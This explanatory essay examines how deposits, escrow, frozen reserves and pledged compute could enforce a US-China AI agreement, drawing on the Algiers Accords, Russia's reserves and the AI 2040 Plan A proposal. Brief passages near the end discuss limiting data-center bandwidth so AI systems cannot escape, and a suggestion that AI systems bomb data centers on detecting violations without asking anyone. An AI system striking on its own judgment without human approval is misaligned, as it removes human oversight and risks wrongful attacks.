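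The United States and China could name such openings in an AI agreement, perhaps as tariff cuts on particular goods. This would need no custodian, and the two governments would agree on the penalty before either was accused of a violation. But the violator would have to carry out the penalty itself, and it might break that promise too. The agreement could therefore also require deposits, and a state that failed to open its market could lose part of its deposit. This would suit minor violations. The penalty for a secret training run has to match what the violator gains, and few governments would promise tariff cuts that large.

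### Returning, increasing and protecting the deposit

Schelling noted in 1960 that a nation about to acquire an unstoppable surprise-attack weapon might want to renounce it, if it had some way to do so, to keep a frightened enemy from striking first. Escrow might be one way, but Patell and Guest see serious difficulties with the release date, the amount and the risk that the depositor takes its assets back by force.

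If the release date is fixed, an aggressive state can wait until it has its money back and then break its promise. Patell and Guest prefer an asset that the state can still use while it is in escrow, so that it can stay there indefinitely. They suggest chips in a foreign data center that the depositor operates remotely. Financial assets remain useful in escrow only in part, by continuing to pay interest to their owner.

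They also suggest returning the deposit long after AI development reaches an agreed threshold. The other states could use that time to catch up or to negotiate a new international order. This arrangement works less well for an agreement that limits development, because a state could pass the threshold in secret.

A deposit could also be staggered, like the classes in Schelling's kindergarten scheme. Each year's new class would arrive before the old one left, so there would always be American children in Russia. The deposit could consist of five equal instalments, each held for five years. One would be due for return each year, and its replacement would arrive first. A state that wanted to leave without forfeiting anything would have to stop replacing instalments, and its rival would notice in the first year, while 80% of the deposit was still in escrow.

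A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government may be too large for any government to accept. Patell and Guest suggest that the balance could rise as the US economy grows, but in the running example any bond tied to GDP would soon fall behind G.

The states could make large increases less risky by splitting them into smaller payments. In another of Schelling's examples, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, and each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they take turns making small contributions, neither ever risks more than one contribution. A $100 billion top-up could likewise be split into ten alternating payments of $10 billion.

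Patell and Guest suggest that the custodian could make recapture harder by destroying the assets as soon as it notices a violation. The violator would then have to overpower its rival and the custodian at the same time. A custodian could wreck chips within minutes, but not hundreds of tonnes of gold. It would also have to recognise the violation immediately, which it could do for an attack on another country but probably not for a hidden training run. Waiting for the panel would give the violator time to act, but a custodian that didn't wait could destroy an honest state's deposit over a false alarm. It might therefore first move the assets to a place that the accused doesn't know, and destroy them only after the panel finds a violation.

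### An illustrative schedule of terms

The following terms are invented for illustration. They use the options above that seem most workable for the United States and China.

| Matter | Illustrative term | Probable objection |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | $100 billion each, in gold or third-country bonds | Both: so much national wealth would be in foreign hands |
| Custody | Five custodians in different countries, four of which must agree to a return | Both: two custodians could block a return |
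| Finding | Nine-member panel; full forfeiture requires all three neutral members | Both: outsiders would judge national security programs |
| Company violations | Ten days to shut the project down | United States: courts might delay a shutdown |
| Forfeiture | 1% for a first minor offence, doubling each time; 100% for an illegal training run | Both: a mistake could cost the whole deposit |
| Proceeds | A fund that neither government controls | The injured state: it would receive no compensation |
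| Return | Five instalments, each held for five years and replaced before its return | Both: a lawful exit would take five years |
| Top-up | The deposit doubles every year, with each increase due a year early | Both: the cost would soon become unaffordable |

The two governments would probably object most strongly to the panel. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. China rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Each would probably demand a veto over findings against itself. A government with that veto could always keep its deposit, so the bond would add no deterrence.

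The top-up rule would be hard to sustain even if both governments accepted it at first. If each deposit started at $100 billion and doubled every year, it would reach $3.2 trillion in year 5, roughly all of China's foreign reserves. In the United States, Congress controls federal spending, so a later Congress could decline to fund an increase that an earlier one had approved.

Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up its sovereignty in this way today, and are not sure it should. A much smaller deposit might be acceptable, such as $1 billion that a government would lose if it turned inspectors away. That could deter a government that would refuse an inspection because it was inconvenient, but not one hiding a training run worth far more than the deposit.

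## Have deposits and seized assets kept states to their agreements?

The closest example of a deposit that worked between hostile governments is the escrow used to end the Tehran hostage crisis. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in November 1979, President Carter froze Iran's assets in American banks. Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, Iran released the last 52 hostages in return for much of that money. Algeria's central bank held about $8 billion in escrow until the hostages had left Iran, so neither government had to act first and trust the other to follow.

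An AI agreement can't be a single exchange like this, because each state has to keep refraining from something for years. But the Accords also included a longer-lasting arrangement for the thousands of claims that American companies and citizens had against Iran, for instance over unpaid contracts. Iran agreed to let a new tribunal in The Hague decide the claims, and to leave some of its money in a Security Account to pay the awards.

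### The Algiers Security Account

The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria*, the main text of the Accords, required Iran and the United States to choose a central bank acceptable to both. According to the Dutch government's gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen (1981), they chose the Dutch central bank, which managed N.V. Settlement Bank, the company that held the money. Algeria's central bank gave the company its instructions, and the Tribunal decided who was owed what.

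According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to the Dutch company in August 1981. The company put $1 billion into the Security Account and sent the rest to Iran. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to restore it to that level promptly. This duty would last until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award, and Iran would then get back whatever was left.

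Awards often took the balance below the floor, and for years Iran topped it up, partly with interest the account had earned. In November 1992 large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million, and this time Iran did not restore it.

Iran argued that the remaining money was enough. By the hearing in November 1999, it said, only two private claims were left, worth no more than $62 million before interest. It also complained that no other state had ever been required to provide such a guarantee and that the United States had posted nothing. The Tribunal replied that the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as Iran paid its debts, but had chosen a fixed minimum.

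The United States brought its complaint in September 1993, and the Tribunal took more than seven years to rule that Iran was in violation. The Tribunal then declined to order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply. Iran did not comply, and the United States brought a second case. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Tribunal "requested" Iran to restore the balance and said it could do nothing more. By then, Iran had been in violation for almost twelve years without paying any penalty.

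Even so, the claimants got their money. At a hearing in 2003, Iran said it had paid every award to American nationals. These awards totaled more than $2 billion. The two governments had separately settled some 3,000 claims of under $250,000 each for a lump sum in 1990. Of these, 1,066 led to awards, according to the US Department of Justice's *Completed Programs*, and those claimants received all of the principal and about 35% of the interest.

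The account seems to have worked when the money was already out of Iran's hands and failed when Iran had to add more. This is discouraging for an AI agreement because Iran's case was easy. The amount it refused to add was at most $246 million, and its remaining debts were shrinking, which reduced its temptation to avoid paying them. In the running example, each state has to raise its bond from 16.2 to 40.3 in one year while its temptation doubles.

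The dispute also suggests a remedy. The United States asked the Tribunal to let it pay any money it owed Iran into the Security Account until the balance was back above the floor. The Tribunal refused, although in 1996 Iran had agreed to put part of a settlement there. An AI agreement could include such a rule from the start, so that any money owed to a state that was behind on its top-ups would go into its deposit first. The rule would work without that state's cooperation, but only if other members owed it money.

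The Tribunal had nine members, three from each government and three from other countries, like the panel in the illustrative schedule of terms. In 2000 one of the Iranian members, Assadollah Noori, rejected the finding that Iran was in violation and called part of the majority's reasoning "manifestly partisan". The Tribunal's slowness is a more serious problem for AI agreements. Nobody disputed that the balance was below $500 million, but the Tribunal took more than seven years to decide whether Iran had to restore it. In Gan's model of a pause, a cheating state catches up with its rival within 12 months.

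The account is also weak evidence about deterrence, because it never took more from Iran than Iran owed. A debtor loses little by trying to avoid its debts if the worst outcome is having to pay them. Iran had other reasons to cooperate, including large claims of its own before the same Tribunal. It also accepted the account when the United States already controlled its money, and no outsider has that control over a great power's main assets.

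### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the G7 countries froze about €300 billion of Russian assets, according to Kommersant's *ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС* (2026). Other accounts give the figure as $300 billion. The frozen assets were roughly half of the Russian central bank's reserves. About €210 billion is in the EU. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) reports that €204 billion is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

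Russia never posted these reserves as a bond, so they aren't an example of a bond failing to prevent a war. Before the invasion, Western leaders threatened severe sanctions but didn't publicly name the central bank's reserves as a target. Russia had seen the United States freeze other countries' reserves, and from 2018 it moved much of its own money out of dollars. But it kept a large share in euros, which suggests that it didn't expect Europe to join a freeze. In March 2022 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody forecasting sanctions had imagined this one.

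If the Kremlin had seen a 10% chance of losing €210 billion, the expected loss would have been €21 billion. If invading had meant forfeiting the money under a treaty, and the Kremlin had put the chance of losing it at 90%, the expected loss would have been €189 billion. No one can know whether that would have stopped the invasion, but the freeze tested a deterrent closer to the smaller expected loss.

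Until late 2025, all 27 EU members had to agree every six months to keep Russia's money frozen, as Magyar Hírlap's *Brüsszel bekeményít* (2025) explains, and Hungary repeatedly threatened to refuse. Even if each renewal had a 97% chance of success, the chance of eight in a row succeeding would be only 78%. Russia therefore had some reason to wait for a renewal to fail instead of ending the war to recover the money.

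On 12 December 2025 the EU removed this danger by using an emergency economic power that needs only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, and Banker's *"Банк России" съди ЕС в Люксембург* (2026) also counts Czechia among the opponents. The same source lists three conditions for releasing the money: Russia must stop the war, pay reparations to Ukraine and no longer pose a serious risk to the European economy.

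These conditions give Russia little reason to stop fighting. In February 2025 the World Bank and its partners estimated that rebuilding Ukraine would cost $524 billion over ten years. If Russia had to pay even half of that, it would spend about $262 billion to recover about $235 billion in reserves. Russia has ruled out paying anything, so it probably regards the reserves as lost whether or not it stops fighting.

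Russia could also do without the money. In 2022 high energy prices gave it a current account surplus (the excess of what it earned abroad over what it spent there) of about $230 billion, close to the whole sum frozen in the EU. The reserves were worth roughly a tenth of Russia's annual output, and the government was evidently prepared to give up far more than that for its aims in Ukraine. It may also have become more tempted to continue as the war went on, since a government that has lost so many soldiers can't easily stop fighting without having gained something.

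The penalty grows a little while the war lasts. The Kyiv Independent reports that the assets earned €3.6 billion in the first part of 2026. Most such income goes to Ukraine, which has received €8 billion in five payments since July 2024. But the assets earn only about 2% a year, so a penalty that grew at this rate would fall far behind a temptation that doubled.

An AI agreement could avoid part of Russia's predicament by taking only some of the deposit at first. Under the illustrative schedule, the custodian takes all $100 billion for an illegal training run, so the violator can't recover any of it by stopping. If the custodian instead took $50 billion at once and the rest only if the state hadn't shut the project down within a month, the state would still have $50 billion at stake when it decided whether to continue. But a state planning to cheat and then stop would risk only half as much.

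Russia has also gone to court over the money. In December 2025 its central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for 18.2 trillion roubles, and in May 2026 the court awarded it about $249 billion, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστήριο της Μόσχας δικαίωσε την Κεντρική Τράπεζα της Ρωσίας* (2026). In July the EU gave European courts the power to stop claimants from enforcing such rulings outside the EU. The Bank of Russia saw the change as a way to protect Euroclear, and by November it was asking a Brussels court to seize the company's records of its contacts with EU institutions, Kommersant reports.

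Euroclear attributes €233 million of direct costs in 2026 to the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. The assets earned about 15 times as much, so it can afford this. A custodian with no such income, or with more property inside a depositor's territory, would be easier to intimidate. The Algiers arrangements reduced this problem. Before any dispute arose, the banks that signed the agreement on running the account, including Iran's central bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, waived any immunity and accepted the jurisdiction of Dutch courts or the Tribunal. An AI agreement could do the same, although a waiver wouldn't stop a depositor's own courts from ruling against the custodian.

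European governments still hesitate to take the principal of Russia's frozen assets, even after its invasion of Ukraine. Senior EU officials told the Kyiv Independent that using the assets would be at the bottom of their list of options for funding Ukraine, partly because doing so would create legal and business risks for Euroclear. Governments would have had less to argue about if a written rule had said in advance when the money was forfeit and who should receive it.

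Every government now knows that it can lose reserves held abroad. China's reserves therefore already work somewhat like a bond, since other countries could freeze them if it seriously breached an agreement. But China can move the money into gold at home before it cheats, which it couldn't do with a proper deposit. The United States keeps few foreign reserves, so China has no comparable sum to freeze.

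### Foreign control of taxes before 1914

Creditors have sometimes gone further and taken control of a government's income. The Ottoman Empire defaulted on its debts in the 1870s, and in 1881 it handed control of several taxes, including those on salt, spirits and silk, to an administration run mainly by European bondholders. In 1905 the United States took over the Dominican Republic's customs houses, left 45% of the revenue to the Dominican government and reserved the rest for that government's creditors.

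Mitchener and Weidenmier (2010), in *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment*, studied such measures between 1870 and 1913. They call them supersanctions, a term that covers both the threat or use of naval force and "fiscal house arrest". After creditors imposed a supersanction, the debtor managed its finances better, the estimated chance of default on its new bonds fell sharply, and it spent no additional time in default.

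This is the kind of direct sanction that Bulow and Rogoff thought lending to governments required, and it seems to have worked where the loss of future loans had not. That's probably partly because foreign officials were already collecting the taxes, so the government couldn't easily divert them and later lenders didn't have to rely on a promise. But where creditors had a choice, they may have sent gunboats mostly to countries that could afford to pay, so some of those countries might have recovered anyway.

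Unlike a fixed deposit, a claim on taxes has the advantage of growing with the economy. The claim could also be large relative to what a government stood to gain by defaulting, because customs duties provided much of a small state's income and the government could gain no more than it owed. The gain from cheating on an AI agreement has no such limit, and tax revenue, like GDP, would grow far too slowly to match it.

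The greater difficulty is that these measures required overwhelming power. When the Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's foreign debts in 1918, French investors, who held much of the debt, had no way to take control of Russian tax revenue. In 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a small fraction of what those investors had lost. No country could send officials to collect customs duties in Shanghai or Los Angeles today, and a state that had won a decisive advantage through AI would be even harder to coerce in this way.

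### A deposit that makes everyone contribute

All of these assets were in foreign hands because of a crisis. In 2009, the economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt asked whether states could use voluntary deposits to provide a public good, something that benefits all of them whether or not they contribute. Under their proposal, if every state posts a deposit, each gets its deposit back once it has contributed its share and loses it if it doesn't contribute. If any state refuses to post, the others get their deposits back and the scheme lapses.

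Suppose five players have 20 units each, and every unit a player contributes gives each of the five 0.4. If all five contribute everything, each ends up with 40. A player that keeps its 20 while the others contribute everything gets 52, a gain of 12. A deposit of more than 12, lost if the player doesn't contribute, removes the incentive to do this. Posting the deposit is also worthwhile, because if a player refuses, the scheme collapses and that player ends up with 20 rather than 40.

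This gives states a reason to join as well as a reason to comply. The rule that one refusal cancels everything would be hard to use among 190 countries, but it suits an agreement between the United States and China, which couldn't go ahead without both of them anyway.

The refund is harder to adapt. A player in this game contributes once, where everyone can see it, and gets the deposit back immediately. A state that promises not to train a large AI system has to keep that promise for as long as the agreement lasts, so its money has to stay in escrow the whole time. If the temptation in the example doubled to 24 after the players had each posted 15, the deposits would be too small to work.

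Experiments can show whether people respond to such incentives. Todd Cherry and David McEvoy (2013) studied deposits, and Werner Raub and Gideon Keren (1993) studied hostages, the subject of Raub's later theory. But in a laboratory the experimenter holds the stakes and decides when a player has lost them, the sums are small, and nobody can become powerful enough during the session to take their money back. Although unusual, the Security Account and the frozen reserves are better evidence on those points.

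### A fund that pays states to comply

A treaty fund could also reward compliance instead of punishing violations. Hans Gersbach, Noemi Hummel and Ralph Winkler proposed this for climate change in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (2021). Countries that join pay a fee into a fund, which invests the money. Each period the fund pays out part of its holdings, with larger shares for countries that have cut their emissions more. If the shares are weighted suitably, the scheme can make any feasible path of emission cuts worthwhile for its members.

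In a small example with invented numbers, two countries each gain 1 for every unit of emissions that either cuts in a year, and cutting *a* units costs a country *a*²/2. Without an agreement, each cuts one unit, because cutting more would cost it more than it would gain. Each then has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 1.5. If both cut two units, each has a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2, for a net gain of 2. But either could get 2.5 by going back to one unit while the other still cuts two, so the temptation to do so is 0.5.

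If the fund now pays out 8 a year in proportion to each country's cuts, each receives 4 while both cut two units. A country that went back to one unit would still gain 0.5 directly, but its payment would fall from 4 to about 2.7. It would lose about 0.8 overall, so it keeps cutting two units.

The fund has to be large. If it earns 5% a year and spends only its income, it needs 160 to pay out 8, so each country has to deposit 80 to secure an agreement worth 0.5 a year to it. Countries can tolerate this only because those that comply earn 5% on their deposits, so they lose nothing unless they could have earned more elsewhere. For their own proposal, Gersbach and his colleagues calculate that a fund of less than 0.5% of world GDP, which is roughly $600 billion today, could keep every country in a club with modest aims.

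The scheme is attractive for AI because a state that complied less would lose income in small steps, and nobody would have to decide on a huge forfeiture. But the payout has to grow with the temptation. If each unit of cuts became twice as valuable, the best cuts would double to four units, while the temptation would rise from 0.5 to 2 and the necessary payout from 8 to 32. In the running example, the temptation quadruples in two years, while an invested fund growing at 5% a year would take about 28 years to quadruple.

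If the fund has only two members, a payment withheld from one goes to the other, which gives each a motive to accuse its rival falsely. Payments would also have to depend on something measurable. If they depended on how many of a state's registered chips stood idle under inspection, for example, a state with a hidden data center would keep collecting them while it cheated.

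## Can data centers and chips serve as the collateral?

A deposit of money has to grow as the temptation to defect grows, and few governments would agree to double their deposit every year. Compute might become more valuable as collateral without any such decision. As AI becomes more powerful, a state's chips do more valuable work, so the state loses more if someone switches them off.

A money bond that scales with the number of installed chips soon becomes too small, because it doesn't account for better algorithms. But if the state pledges the chips themselves, better algorithms also make the collateral more valuable. Suppose that each year the state adds 40% more chips and each chip's work becomes about 43% more valuable. Collateral worth 12.5 in year 0 then doubles every year and is worth 100 in year 3, more than the 89.4 needed in the running example.

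Companies are already buying the chips, so no legislature has to fund the collateral. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2% of US GDP. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* cites projections that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will pass $1 trillion by 2027. Both sums are several times the $100 billion deposit that seemed politically difficult to raise in cash.

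Losing compute can also be a disabling penalty, so the states may need a much smaller additional bond. The loss can stop a training run, and because a finished system still needs chips to run, even a late response removes part of what the violator stood to gain.

How much a defector loses depends on how quickly it can replace the hardware. If it can buy new chips in six months, it loses the price of the old ones and six months of computing. An agreement that doesn't cover chip factories is therefore a much weaker deterrent than the value of the data centers suggests. More compute also makes a secret program faster, so the collateral adds to the temptation to defect that it is supposed to offset.

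### Chips in another country

Harack and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which a state keeps chips in another jurisdiction and uses them remotely. The host country controls the building and the power supply, and it cuts the power if the owner breaks the agreement. Patell and Guest prefer this deposit because it can stay in place indefinitely.

The share of chips abroad matters more than their number. Suppose a forbidden training run would take three months on all of a state's chips. If host countries switch off 80% of them, the run takes 15 months on the rest, which is longer than the 12-month window at the start of Gan's example. If they can switch off only half, it takes six months. Governments will want to keep military and intelligence work at home, and that alone may make them resist sending 80% of their compute abroad.

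A state could try to bring its chips home before cheating, but the host would probably notice, since 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers at eight to a server. The agreement could also treat any unapproved removal as a violation. The state might instead seize the data center by force, or threaten the host into leaving the power on. A host also takes on risks from other conflicts. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

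### Mutually assured compute destruction

The most detailed version of this idea is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that describes year by year what the group thinks governments should do. It calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the proposed deal between the United States and China in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that both governments can audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, stopping for some years once AI reaches the level of the most able humans.

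In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson explains how "mutually assured compute destruction" would penalize cheating. The United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would run only as long as they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China. If China detected a breach, it would destroy the American data centers and stop sending the messages. China's data centers would be in Canada, and its chips would depend on messages from the United States in the same way.

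The geography makes recapture difficult. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so American troops could not easily reach it, and a Chinese force would have to cross the Pacific to reach Canada. The plan also puts each country's chip factories and robots in special economic zones that the other can destroy, because a defector could otherwise rebuild quickly.

Neither Canada nor Mongolia has agreed to host the data centers. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats them as convenient locations, although both are sovereign states that would bargain for their own interests. One critic quoted by Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centers, especially if Canada's appeal is that the United States can easily attack them. Zvi thinks this is one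 of the easier problems if the host earns enough. That may be true of a few sites, but a country that hosts most of a superpower's computing has considerable leverage over it, which may worry the superpower more than it worries the host's voters.

### More collateral, faster breakouts

Davidson's main objection is that the plan lets compute accumulate for years while holding back software, which would make a later intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly build better successors) faster. He estimates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. He cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

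The table assumes an explosion that would last a year with 2030's compute. The last column shows how quickly inspectors would have to find it, on average, to have an 80% chance of doing so before it ended.

| Year | Compute (2030 = 1) | Length of the explosion | Average time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 9 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 9 hours |

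These lengths assume that one project uses all the world's compute. At the same rate, a defector with 35% of it would take about twice as long, which is still little more than a day in 2040.

Software adds to the problem. Under the plan, companies publish new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, so a defector could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. The collateral grows with the stakes, by about fivefold a year until 2033, but the time to respond to a defection shrinks.

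The AI Futures Project knew of this objection before it published. Its answer, according to Zvi, is partly that the threat of destruction deters anyone from lighting the tinder. It also prefers hardware because more compute lets developers use very large models that reason in readable text, whereas smaller and more efficient models might reason in a form that humans can't follow. In replies to readers of its announcement, the project adds that anyone can copy a published algorithm, so companies have less reason to invest in finding new ones and progress comes mostly from hardware.

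How serious the objection is depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion was coming anyway and would almost certainly have been fatal, speeding it up does little additional harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented one, the plan could make it possible.

Davidson leans towards the reverse, at least at first: banning new data centers and chip factories, and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. He mainly argues that governments could switch to building hardware later, but would struggle to destroy hardware that had become enormously valuable. He concedes that software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and isn't sure which approach is safer. For a penalty, his version has the clear advantage that the time to respond doesn't shrink to hours. But the states would have less collateral, so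 they would depend more on inspection or on money.

### The chips that nobody finds

Chips can serve as collateral only if the other side knows about them. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because they sit in enormous data centers or appear in the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Assuming the worst about the other 1.5%, the project calculates that a hidden effort would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

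The hidden project is slow because it has far less compute than its legal rivals. In one branch of the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so legal research has about 200 times as much compute.

Smuggling suggests that the hidden share of chips could be higher than 1.5%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of export controls through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute. Inspectors could find many of these chips if, as may be the case, they run in ordinary commercial data centers, but could not trace them through Nvidia's records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a million of the world's 20 million advanced chips would remain unaccounted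 for, which is 5%. On the crude assumption that a hidden project's speed rises in proportion to its compute, a project with 5% instead of 1.5% would need three years instead of ten.

Hidden chips also matter more after a penalty than before it. While the legal data centers are running, hiding 1.5% of the chips gives a state only a minor advantage. If each side destroys the other's data centers, the state with hidden chips may own most of the remaining working compute. The plan accounts for this risk by letting each country keep some chips in "cold storage", out of the other's reach. Hidden chips would also wear out, perhaps after about five years of use, and would be hard to replace if inspectors watched every chip factory.

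Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, pointed out in the discussion of its announcement that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under the plan but might gain a lot if the world had dismantled its chip industry. A reader who favours dismantling it replied that under Plan A, a secret project that built the most capable AI could try to take over some of the legal data centers and robots, whereas there would be none to take over if the industry were gone.

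### AI that needs fewer chips

Compute is good collateral only while dangerous AI needs a lot of it. If better algorithms halve the number of chips needed each year, a system that takes 100,000 H100s today would take fewer than 10,000 in a little over three years and about 100 in ten. Satellite images may no longer reveal the site once it needs fewer than 10,000. Alexander accepts that once academic hardware can train a dangerous system, no agreement between rivals who distrust each other can work, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. This is one of his reasons for wanting the plan to achieve its aims within a decade or two.

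Some readers of the plan expect the problem sooner. One argued that researchers who remain free to publish will probably discover a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict the spread of such research as they did with work on radar and nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he would consider such limits if governments wanted to go that far. Another participant noted that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such a method, both could use it in secret.

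One reason for more optimism is that sudden design improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare, according to a reply in the online discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Training across scattered machines also has a poor record so far. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful attempt at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

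The past may be a poor guide here, since AI systems now do some of the research. Romeo Dean, another of the plan's authors, has conceded that publishing everything won't slow algorithmic progress enough and that most of the slowing would have to come from regulators. If regulators failed, the collateral would keep its commercial value, so losing it would still punish a defector, but the loss would no longer stop the defection.

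### Would the injured side destroy the data centers?

Davidson is most worried that a government able to destroy its rival's compute would decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the deterrent requires the injured side to attack first, knowing that it will probably lose its own data centers in return. If the United States defects, China can destroy the American sites and probably lose its own, or it can join the race and keep them.

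Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would suffer a loss of 60 if it lost its data centers, factories and robots, and a loss of 200 from an AI catastrophe or American domination. Destroying the American sites is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of the worse outcome by more than 30 percentage points. If China acts early and reduces the chance from 50% to 10%, it lowers its expected loss by 80 and gives up 60. If the United States has already copied its new system to a safe place, destruction might reduce the chance only to 30%. That would lower China's expected loss by 40, which is less than the 60 it would give up, so a rational government would hold back.

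The loss from carrying out the threat also grows over time. If China's economy came to depend so heavily on AI that it would lose 120 if its share were destroyed, destroying the collateral would have to reduce the chance of disaster by more than 60 points to be worthwhile. So when both sides post collateral and each can retaliate, collateral that grows with the stakes deters a potential defector more, but it also makes the other side more reluctant to act.

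The chips in cold storage further weaken China's threat. According to Forethought, the plan gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and China 20% by 2040. The stocks in cold storage, however, match the shares from before the deal, 80% and 8%. If each side destroyed the other's data centers, China would fall from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. An American government thinking of cheating could expect to lose most of its chips and still end up further ahead of China. Equal stocks in cold storage would fix this, but the United States would give up its insurance against the deal collapsing.

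Before anyone noticed, the defector could also disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, copy its models and algorithms out of the data centers a little at a time, and prepare to disrupt its rival's forces or fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests banning each state's military from anywhere near its own data centers. In Alexander's account of the security around the sites, the data centers' connections would be so slow that sending a model out would take decades. This is meant to stop AI systems from escaping, but it would also partly protect against copying. For a two-terabyte model, it means a connection of about 10,000 bits a second, or some 200 words of text a second. A data center that serves millions of customers has to send out far more than that, so inspectors would also have to check what the traffic contained.

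Domestic politics would probably make the threat even less credible. Davidson notes that Nvidia managed to lobby Washington over export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the physical economy. The threat stays credible only if both governments remain convinced that a fast intelligence explosion is intolerably dangerous, and a new president might not share that view.

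As a possible fix, he suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without asking anyone. This would prevent hesitation but leave no chance to catch a mistake. If such a system had a 1% chance each year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in ten years would be almost 10%. A defector would also try to corrupt the system before cheating, and might find that easier than persuading a whole government to ignore the violation.

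### Nothing between an argument and destruction

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan covers the destruction of chips in great detail but barely addresses how to settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The president calls Xi, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critique contrasts this with the WTO, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. It argues that neither state is likely to give its rival the power to wreck its economy without rules for what happens before that power is used.

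Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt something better. He thinks transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments improvised everything else. His critic answered that the lack of structure would itself stop states from signing.

The critic also fears that a government might use its power to destroy the collateral for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips. An erratic leader might do the same during an unrelated crisis. Nuclear powers can watch for missiles on radar, and each knows that the other can too, but nothing so clear would signal the start of a dangerous AI project. A government might therefore have to act on the judgment of experts who disagree.

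This danger grows with the number of states that can start the destruction. Zvi quotes Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who counts between two and five actors that could each bring about a global "compute winter". Buterin considers this better than letting them cut off their opponents while exempting themselves. Still, if each of five states had a 1% chance a year of misusing the power, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years is about 40%, compared with about 18% for two states. A third power also complicates the original bargain. If some of Europe's data centers were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones within its reach, and China and Europe could cheat together.

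The "continue" messages could fill much of this gap, because a state can stop sending them without destroying anything. The two governments might agree to shut down a suspected site for one day if an inspection is refused, and to shut down all the violator's sites after a confirmed violation until inspectors clear them. If a tenth of an economy's output depended on those chips, a week without them would cost about 0.2% of a year's output. A government could credibly threaten that, and an honest state would survive a false alarm. Explosives would then be needed only if a defector found a way to keep its chips running.

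### Chips that stop by themselves

Such messages only work if the chips can't run without them. One design is Aarne and Petrie's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which add a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could, for example, let the chip run for 24 hours after each valid message and stop it if another doesn't arrive in time. The rival signs each message with a secret key, and the processor can check the signature but can't produce one. If someone tampers with the hardware, the processor can erase the keys that the chip needs to work.

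Patell and Guest consider a related idea, automatic degradation, in which an asset loses its usefulness without anyone deciding to punish. Chips that expire unless renewed are one example. The injured side punishes by not renewing them, much as sanctions return by default under a snapback. This helps with Davidson's worry about hesitation, since a government that can't agree on what to do sends no renewal message and the rival's chips stop working. The rival may still withhold its own renewal messages in return, so the punishment can still harm the punisher.

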